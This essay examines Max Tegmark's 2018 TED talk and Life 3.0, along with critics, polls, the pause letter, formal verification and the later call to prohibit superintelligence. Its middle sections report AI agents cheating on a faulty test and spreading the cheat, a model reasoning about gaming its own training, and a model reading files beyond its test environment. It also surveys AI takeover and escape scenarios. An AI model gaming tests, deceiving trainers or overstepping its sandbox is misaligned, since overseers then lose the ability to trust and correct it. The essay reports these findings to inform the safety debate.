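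Tegmark himself doubts that an AI's goals would last. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then learns that souls don't exist, which leaves its goal undefined. Other goals, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, might turn out to be undefined too.

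His other argument is about birth control. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, but once they understood this they began to frustrate that "goal" with contraceptives, and an AI might likewise come to frustrate the goals humans give it. But as Tegmark says himself, people were only ever loyal to their feelings, such as the desire for sex, and they still have those feelings. They didn't abandon the goal of passing on their genes, because they never had it. The example is better evidence that an AI may never adopt the goal its designers had in mind, because training gives it a different one that merely coincided with it.

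Tegmark concludes from physics that a well-defined goal would have to specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, and that nobody has found a final goal that is both definable and desirable. This standard seems too strict. People pursue justice without an exact definition and revise their ideas of it as they go, and an AI could ask for guidance when a goal stopped making sense. But it would have to remain willing to accept the answer, so much depends on whether AI can be made corrigible.

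### Pinker's objections and the evidence of 2026

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejected such fears in *Enlightenment Now*, published two months before the talk. He argued that people who expect AI to seize power are projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto it. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not include a wish to dominate. He also found it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world yet stupid enough to cause havoc by misunderstanding its instructions.

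Tegmark agrees that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that nobody should assume AGI will have competitive instincts. But he replies that AGI can be dangerous without them, because the sheep robot acquires a gun without any ambition. Pinker is also right that a capable AI will usually understand its orders, but it may not follow them if its training rewarded something slightly different.

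*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something close to this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty. They could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty.

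Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams, the rate was 94% among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted and 4% among those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

These agents could see the rule. Many wrote that the earlier acceptance made the cheat permissible, so some may have concluded that the rule no longer applied. If so, they made the kind of blunder Pinker thought a clever machine wouldn't make.

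Yet none of the agents was seeking power, and they didn't all cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In one experiment, a warning from an honest agent cut the number of cheaters from 61 out of 80 to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Vaid notes that he planted the first cheat himself in most experiments and used only programming tasks. He also tested only one Anthropic model, and other researchers had found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. The experiments did not retrain the models, so the results have little to do with goal retention. Among fresh agents that took over a new problem with only an earlier agent's notes, 39% cheated if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, little more than the 32% that cheated if it had not.

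The safety organisation Apollo Research has more direct evidence on retention. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that this Chinese language model occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect its later training. For example, it sometimes reasons that a bad action might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely. It did this without being prompted, in test environments that didn't mention training.

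This resembles the behaviour Omohundro predicted, in which an AI acts to keep its present goals. Højmark and Newman say the model appears to believe it is protecting goals its developers want. They worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well during training so that developers leave those goals alone, and pursue them afterwards. They give examples of this reasoning but do not show a model successfully resisting training. Their best guess is that this reasoning developed as the model tried to work out what would earn a reward.

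Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos 5.1 offers some evidence for Pinker's side. Anthropic found misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, all of it aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any independent goal, and found no long-term strategic deception. However, an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment, and the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Monitoring by a developer can also miss skilled deception. Still, today's models mostly seem to cut corners on the jobs people give them, which is a small-scale problem of competence without malice.

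### Which future does Tegmark want?

Even perfect alignment would leave open whose goals an AI should serve. Tegmark said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "tech nerds like myself" shouldn't settle this alone, and that if nobody else discusses it, "a bunch of dudes in some tech company" will decide.

He weighs four futures in the talk, out of twelve in the book. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises all twelve.

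| Scenario | Superintelligence | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Many, living freely | Property rights protect them |
| Benevolent dictator | Openly runs society | They live well under its strict rules |
| Protector god | Helps in secret | They feel in control of their lives |
| Zookeeper | All-powerful | It keeps some of them, who lament their fate |
| Enslaved god | Confined by people | Its controllers can use it for good or ill |
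| Gatekeeper | Only prevents rivals | They govern themselves, but technology stalls |
| Egalitarian utopia | None | They have a guaranteed income and no property |
| 1984 | None | A human surveillance state bans the research |
| Reversion | None | They go back to a simple life like that of the Amish |
| Descendants | Replaces humanity | They die out, proud of their successors |
| Conquerors | Takes control | It kills them all |
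| Self-destruction | None | They wipe themselves out by other means |

Some of Tegmark's colleagues want to keep a superintelligence under human control, as an "enslaved god" that produces technology and wealth. He objects that such power would corrupt the people who held it, that the AI might break out, and that enslaving a superior mind may be wrong. In *Life 3.0* he considers avoiding the moral problem by building an AI without consciousness. But if that AI escaped and killed everyone, nobody would be left to experience anything, which he thinks is arguably the worst outcome.

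Other colleagues would accept human extinction if the AIs were worthy descendants. Tegmark asks how anyone would know that the AIs were conscious and had really adopted humanity's best values, and whether people who don't want to go extinct should have a say. The book adds that, viewed over billions of years, this future differs from conquest by AI only in how the last generations of humans feel about it.

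Tegmark dismisses giving up advanced technology as "suicide from a cosmic perspective", because an asteroid or supervolcano would eventually wipe out humanity. This is a good argument against stopping forever, but it gives little reason not to wait. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so the risk over a century is around one in a million. People with stone tools survived the Toba supereruption 74,000 years ago, and in 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit without AGI. *Life 3.0* makes the more practical objection that countries that kept a powerful technology would overtake those that gave it up, so only a global totalitarian state could enforce broad restraint. This is in some tension with Tegmark's later call to prohibit superintelligence, although banning one technology would require less restraint.

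### Does friendly AI settle whose goals count?

Tegmark prefers friendly AI, an idea he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who set out to describe the design of a benevolent AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). In Tegmark's version, the AI is free but treats people well because it shares their values. People could choose to live in a pious society, at a permanent party or by unspoilt beaches.

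In *Life 3.0*, the term "friendly AI" covers very different futures, including the benevolent dictator, the protector god, the libertarian utopia and even the zookeeper. The talk's closing vision comes closest to the benevolent dictator scenario, in which an AI divides the Earth into sectors for knowledge, art, religion, pleasure and wildlife. The book also describes drawbacks that the talk left out. Everyone wears a bracelet through which the AI can watch, sedate or execute them. Nobody can challenge its rule, and many people find their lives pleasant but meaningless because the AI has already solved every real problem.

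Letting people choose between societies settles some disagreements, such as whether to live by strict religious rules or none. But many moral beliefs are about how everyone should live. A person who thinks eating meat is murder will not be satisfied with a vegetarian sector next to one full of slaughterhouses. Tegmark acknowledges in the book that many people would be outraged by what happens in other sectors.

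The sectors also need common rules, which someone has to choose. In the book, the AI teaches every child that they are free to move elsewhere. A strict religious community might consider this an attack on its way of life, while its opponents might consider it the least a child is owed. Teaching it puts the child's freedom above the community's wishes. Friendly AI therefore depends on people first settling whose values should prevail in such conflicts. The people who build it will have great power over that decision, so Tegmark's warning about power and corruption applies to them too.

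### Do most people want superintelligence?

Tegmark says in the talk that an opinion poll showed "most people" want superintelligence, but he gives no percentage. The results he published in *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) came from the first 14,866 people to answer questions on the Future of Life Institute's website. The same page invited readers to order *Life 3.0*.

A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. But these respondents chose to take part, and people who visit a website about the future of AI are probably keener on AI than most. Adding more respondents of the same kind wouldn't correct for that, so the poll can show what Tegmark's audience thought but not what most people want.

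The institute later commissioned a better poll. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 randomly selected American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The pollsters weighted the answers to match the national population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% thought developers should either wait for proof that people can control superhuman AI safely or never build it. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

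The 2017 and 2025 polls can't show that the public has turned against superintelligence, because their respondents and questions differed. The 2017 respondents were readers of a website available in several languages, while those in 2025 were American adults. In 2017, Tegmark asked whether people wanted there to be superintelligence, after telling them that everything they love about civilisation is arguably the product of intelligence and that some people worry about losing control. In 2025, the pollsters asked how it should be developed, after telling people that critics warn of "extreme risks" and that AI might go from expert to superhuman level within weeks.

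The answers may not conflict. According to Bryson Gillette, the 64% includes 30% who said never, which leaves about 34% who would wait for proof of safety. Many of that 34% could have answered yes to Tegmark's 2017 question, which included no safety condition or date.

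## How were the talk and the book received, and how has Tegmark's position changed?

The talk found a fair-sized audience but drew very little published criticism. *The most popular TED Talks on Artificial Intelligence*, a ranking by the speakers' bureau VBQ Speakers, placed it 25th in August 2023, with 1,525,526 plays. Sam Harris's 2016 talk, which gave a similar warning, had 6.1 million. TED's page showed 1,663,696 plays for Tegmark's talk in mid-June 2026, so only about 8% came after August 2023, although AI was far more in the news in that period.

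Critics had already had their say about *Life 3.0*, and much of what they wrote applies to the talk as well.

### What did reviewers think of *Life 3.0*?

The book spent two weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, and Barack Obama named it among his favourites of 2018. Stuart Russell wrote in *Nature* that he was "unlikely to disagree strongly" with its premise, that decisions people make now may determine whether life flourishes for billions of years. Russell was hardly neutral, since he advised the Future of Life Institute and had attended the Asilomar conference.

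The historian Yuval Noah Harari was more critical in a *Guardian* review, which Gulf News reprinted as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*. He thought Tegmark paid too little attention to what happens when AI meets biotechnology. He argued that long before superintelligence, fairly crude AI will be able to predict people's feelings and manipulate their desires, and elections and markets will stop working as they should. He called this "apocalypse by shopping". The objection applies even more to the talk, in which Tegmark says almost nothing about manipulation. Harari also doubted that politicians who struggle to plan for decades could plan for millennia. Lawmakers have since taken up AI, but their debates are about the next few models.

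In *When Machines Run Amok* (2017), his review of the book for the *Wall Street Journal*, Frank Rose complained that Tegmark neither refutes nor champions most of his futures, which makes the exercise seem "divorced from reality". Rose found the invitation to choose a future "quite noble, if a tad naive", until he saw that the website for the debate was full of advertising for the book. The complaint about neutrality doesn't apply to the talk, where Tegmark rejects several futures and says which one he prefers. But the talk is open to the charge of naivety, because he never explains how billions of people would make such a choice or get companies to respect it.

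In July 2017, a *Publishers Weekly* reviewer wrote that the call for strong controls in *Life 3.0* "sits awkwardly" beside the admission that controlling a superintelligence will be almost impossible. Tegmark's answer in the talk is that an AI with the right goals wouldn't need controlling. But this depends entirely on goal alignment, which nobody knew how to achieve in 2018.

In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, the physicist Brian Keating (2018) found the case for caution persuasive. But he also saw too much hero worship of Elon Musk, too many plugs for the institute, and no solutions for the AI that already annoyed people. He asked what would happen if two AIs fought over scarce resources, a question also left unanswered in the talk.

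Keating was a little unfair about present-day AI. The science journalist Dan Falk, in Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, pointed out that the book covers robot judges, software biased against African-Americans, and whether a defendant has a right to know why a machine convicted them. Tegmark had to leave most of this out of his short talk, where he mentions weapons, inequality and hackable computers, but not bias. Someone who knows only the talk could easily underestimate his interest in present harms.

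In *Prometheus Wired*, a review for the *New Left Review*, Leonardo Impett objected to the form of the argument, calling the book a "technofuturist version of Pascal's wager". Pascal argued that people should bet on God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Such reasoning is weak because it works equally well for any god or any imagined catastrophe. The comparison would be damaging if Tegmark relied on a tiny probability, but the researchers surveyed in 2016 thought human-level AI was far more likely than that. The chance that such machines would then escape control is much harder to estimate, so Impett's objection is fair on that point.

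In *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, Tom Johnson (2026), a technical writer who read *Life 3.0* with an AI book club, finds the book's questions about self-improvement and alignment still highly relevant, though he briefly had trouble following the discussion of black holes and quasars. He thinks a version written today would be more urgent and practical. The Asilomar Principles seem "somewhat naive and unrealistic" to him because companies and countries are competing too hard to follow them. He compares the principles to United Nations rulings that much of the world ignores.

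### Does superintelligence distract from present harms?

A wider group of critics thinks that Tegmark and his institute draw attention away from what AI companies are already doing. Four of them, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded to the institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The letter cited their well-known 2021 paper on language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, as evidence of the risks from AI with "human-competitive intelligence". They objected that the paper had warned against attributing such intelligence to language models. They wanted regulators to tackle the exploitation of workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

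Musk gave them some ammunition. He signed the letter in the same month in which he incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

Tegmark (2023) replied in a *Time* essay, *Don't look up*. He wrote that he supports more work on bias, surveillance, job losses and concentrated power. But he argued that refusing to discuss superintelligence because it distracts from these issues is like refusing to discuss an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change. The analogy assumes that superintelligence is an approaching threat, which his critics dispute.

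In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract people from immediate harms, using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about readers but weaker evidence about legislatures, which have time for only a few AI bills and have to choose what goes into them.

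### The Munk Debate

In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against them.

Mitchell argued that the disaster scenarios rest on speculation rather than evidence. Like Pinker, she found incoherent the idea of a machine that could outthink everybody and still fail to grasp what people meant. LeCun said that language models can't plan and don't understand the physical world, so human-level AI would need new designs. He thought engineers would build safety into those designs, as they had with jet engines. Tegmark replied that he and Bengio didn't have to show that disaster was likely, only that the risk was too large to dismiss.

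He had addressed a version of LeCun's first point earlier, in 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work on AI*. He said people were wrong to assume that they must understand human intelligence before they can surpass it. He compared this to flight, where people cross the Atlantic in aeroplanes rather than mechanical birds. Aeroplanes came before mechanical birds because they were simpler, even though they use more energy than birds do.

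The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after it. Mitchell and LeCun, who opposed the motion, won because the rules reward the side that changes more minds. A three-point shift in one audience is weak evidence of who was right, and later events are better evidence. OpenAI's agents now complete many research tasks that would take a person several hours, so LeCun's claim about planning looks much weaker than it did. His claim about the physical world has held up better, as with Brooks's home robots.

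### From a pause to a "suicide race"

In the March 2023 letter, Tegmark's institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading company paused. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to pause, because their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, noted that companies had instead sped up since the letter.

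In Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024), the writer Mathias Sundin objected that a disaster doesn't become likely just because people can imagine it. That is true, but a year without a disaster is also weak evidence against the letter, since its signatories were mainly worried about systems that didn't exist yet.

According to a summary of his 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, Tegmark said that building unsafe AI quickly "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". The winner of an arms race gains something. If an out-of-control AI would be bad for everyone, including the country that built it, then every country has a selfish reason to stop. Tegmark thought enough public pressure could make governments see this.

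The argument doesn't account for a company that agrees with Tegmark about the danger but has no reason to trust its rivals to stop. Suppose a company thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it wins the race and 30% if a more careless rival wins. It would be safest if both stopped, but if the rival won't, the company can tell itself that racing makes the world safer. Dario Amodei, for example, thinks the risk is high and races anyway. Tegmark quoted Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% risk in the autumn of 2023, while Amodei's company was building some of the most capable models in the world.

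Tegmark nevertheless insists that the outcome is open. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, he told the US Senate's forum on AI that uncontrollable systems are "not inevitable" and that investors and profit incentives drive the race towards them. On this point he sounds rather like the critics who accuse him of ignoring corporate power.

### Could people prove that an AI is safe?

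Tegmark returned to TED in October 2023 with *How to Keep AI Under Control*. Looking back on the 2018 talk, he said that things had gone even worse than he had feared. AI had advanced very quickly, and governments had let AI companies get that far without meaningful regulation. AGI, which most people had thought was decades away, now seemed perhaps a few years away. He also presented a technical plan, which the 2018 talk had lacked.

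The plan depends on formal verification, a branch of computer science in which people prove that a program does what it should. Ordinary tests only show that a program works on the inputs somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every possible input. Two 64-bit numbers, for example, can form about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs, so a computer that tested an addition program on a billion pairs a second would need around 10^22 years to try them all.

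Under Tegmark's plan, people write a precise specification of the tool they want. A powerful AI writes the program, together with a proof that the program meets the specification. A short, simple program then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Similarly, few people can quickly find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 do.

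Neural networks need an extra step because nobody can tell what they have learned by reading the billions of numbers inside them. Tegmark proposes having one AI learn a task and another extract its method as ordinary code. In his example, a small network learned to add through training, an AI tool turned its method into a Python program, and a verification tool called Dafny proved that the program adds any numbers correctly.

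In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extend the idea from software to the physical world. They want even an inscrutable AI to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and they call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) uses "provable" to mean that the laws of physics would make the harm impossible, however clever the adversary.

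Most critics agree only up to this point. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while AI does its damage in the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which guaranteed that certain bugs would not occur but not that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect code would leave the other 80%. Biology is harder still, he says, because proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

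One commenter on Dickson's essay called this a straw man. Supporters of the approach want narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, or AI chips that work only in an approved place. These seem much more achievable, but they are also much less than Tegmark and Omohundro promised, because a synthesiser that cannot make smallpox might still make a new pathogen.

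Writing the specification is a problem too. *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* asks how anyone would write "do not kill humans" in formal terms when nobody can formally define a human. A program proven to switch itself off within a day might also keep running by exploiting an operating system bug that the proof left out. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs only shift the problem to showing that the model of the world matches the world.

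Tegmark has made more progress with ordinary software. In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that when people supplied the specification, AI wrote both a program and a valid proof for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in the programming language Rust and 27% in the proof language Lean. The failures are fairly harmless, because the checker rejects a bad proof and people don't get their program. His group is now helping to verify the messaging app Signal. Such verification would make it harder for an AI to hack its way around the internet. But the success rates don't address the critics' doubt that people can write the right specification.

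### From friendly AI to a prohibition

The plan's goal also changed. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro presented proofs as a path to controllable AGI. By November 2024, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), Tegmark was recommending verified "tool AI" instead of AGI, and comparing people who would build AGI to Icarus, who flew too close to the sun. He thinks such tools could still help cure cancer and take people into space.

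Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute with Tegmark, made the same case at length a few months later in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He called for blocking the development of AGI and superintelligence so that AI remains a tool rather than "a new species that replaces and eventually supplants us".

In October 2025 the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The pause letter would have stopped all training beyond GPT-4 for six months. The statement's signatories ask for a much longer halt, but only on superintelligence, so companies could go on improving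 chatbots and medical AI indefinitely.

Developers would find it hard to know where to stop. They can't always predict what a new model will be able to do, and if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, a company could pass the limit without planning to. A government would need a limit it can measure in advance, such as one on computing power. The statement doesn't set one, and it doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus.

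The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of 2026, which Tegmark helped organise, repeats the demand for a prohibition and adds others, including legal accountability for AI companies and limits on the concentration of power. Gebru and Bender asked for much the same in 2023, though for different reasons.

Tegmark has since called superintelligence a new species in interviews. The phrase is a little misleading, because species evolved to survive and reproduce, and an AI need not have either goal. The idea isn't new for him, since "Life 3.0" already meant a successor to humanity, and in 2018 he took seriously the colleagues who would welcome one.

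Tegmark's goal has changed. In the 2018 talk he wanted people to build a superintelligence that shared their values and then leave it free. Now he wants them to build tools, and not to build superintelligence unless scientists can show that it would stay under control. He also asks governments for binding rules instead of relying on researchers to agree on principles and keep to them. His account of the danger has hardly changed. He still thinks that AGI could set off an intelligence explosion, that the threat comes from competent AI with the wrong goals, and that people have to get AGI right the first time. He has not ruled out superintelligence forever, since the prohibition he supports could end if its two conditions were met.
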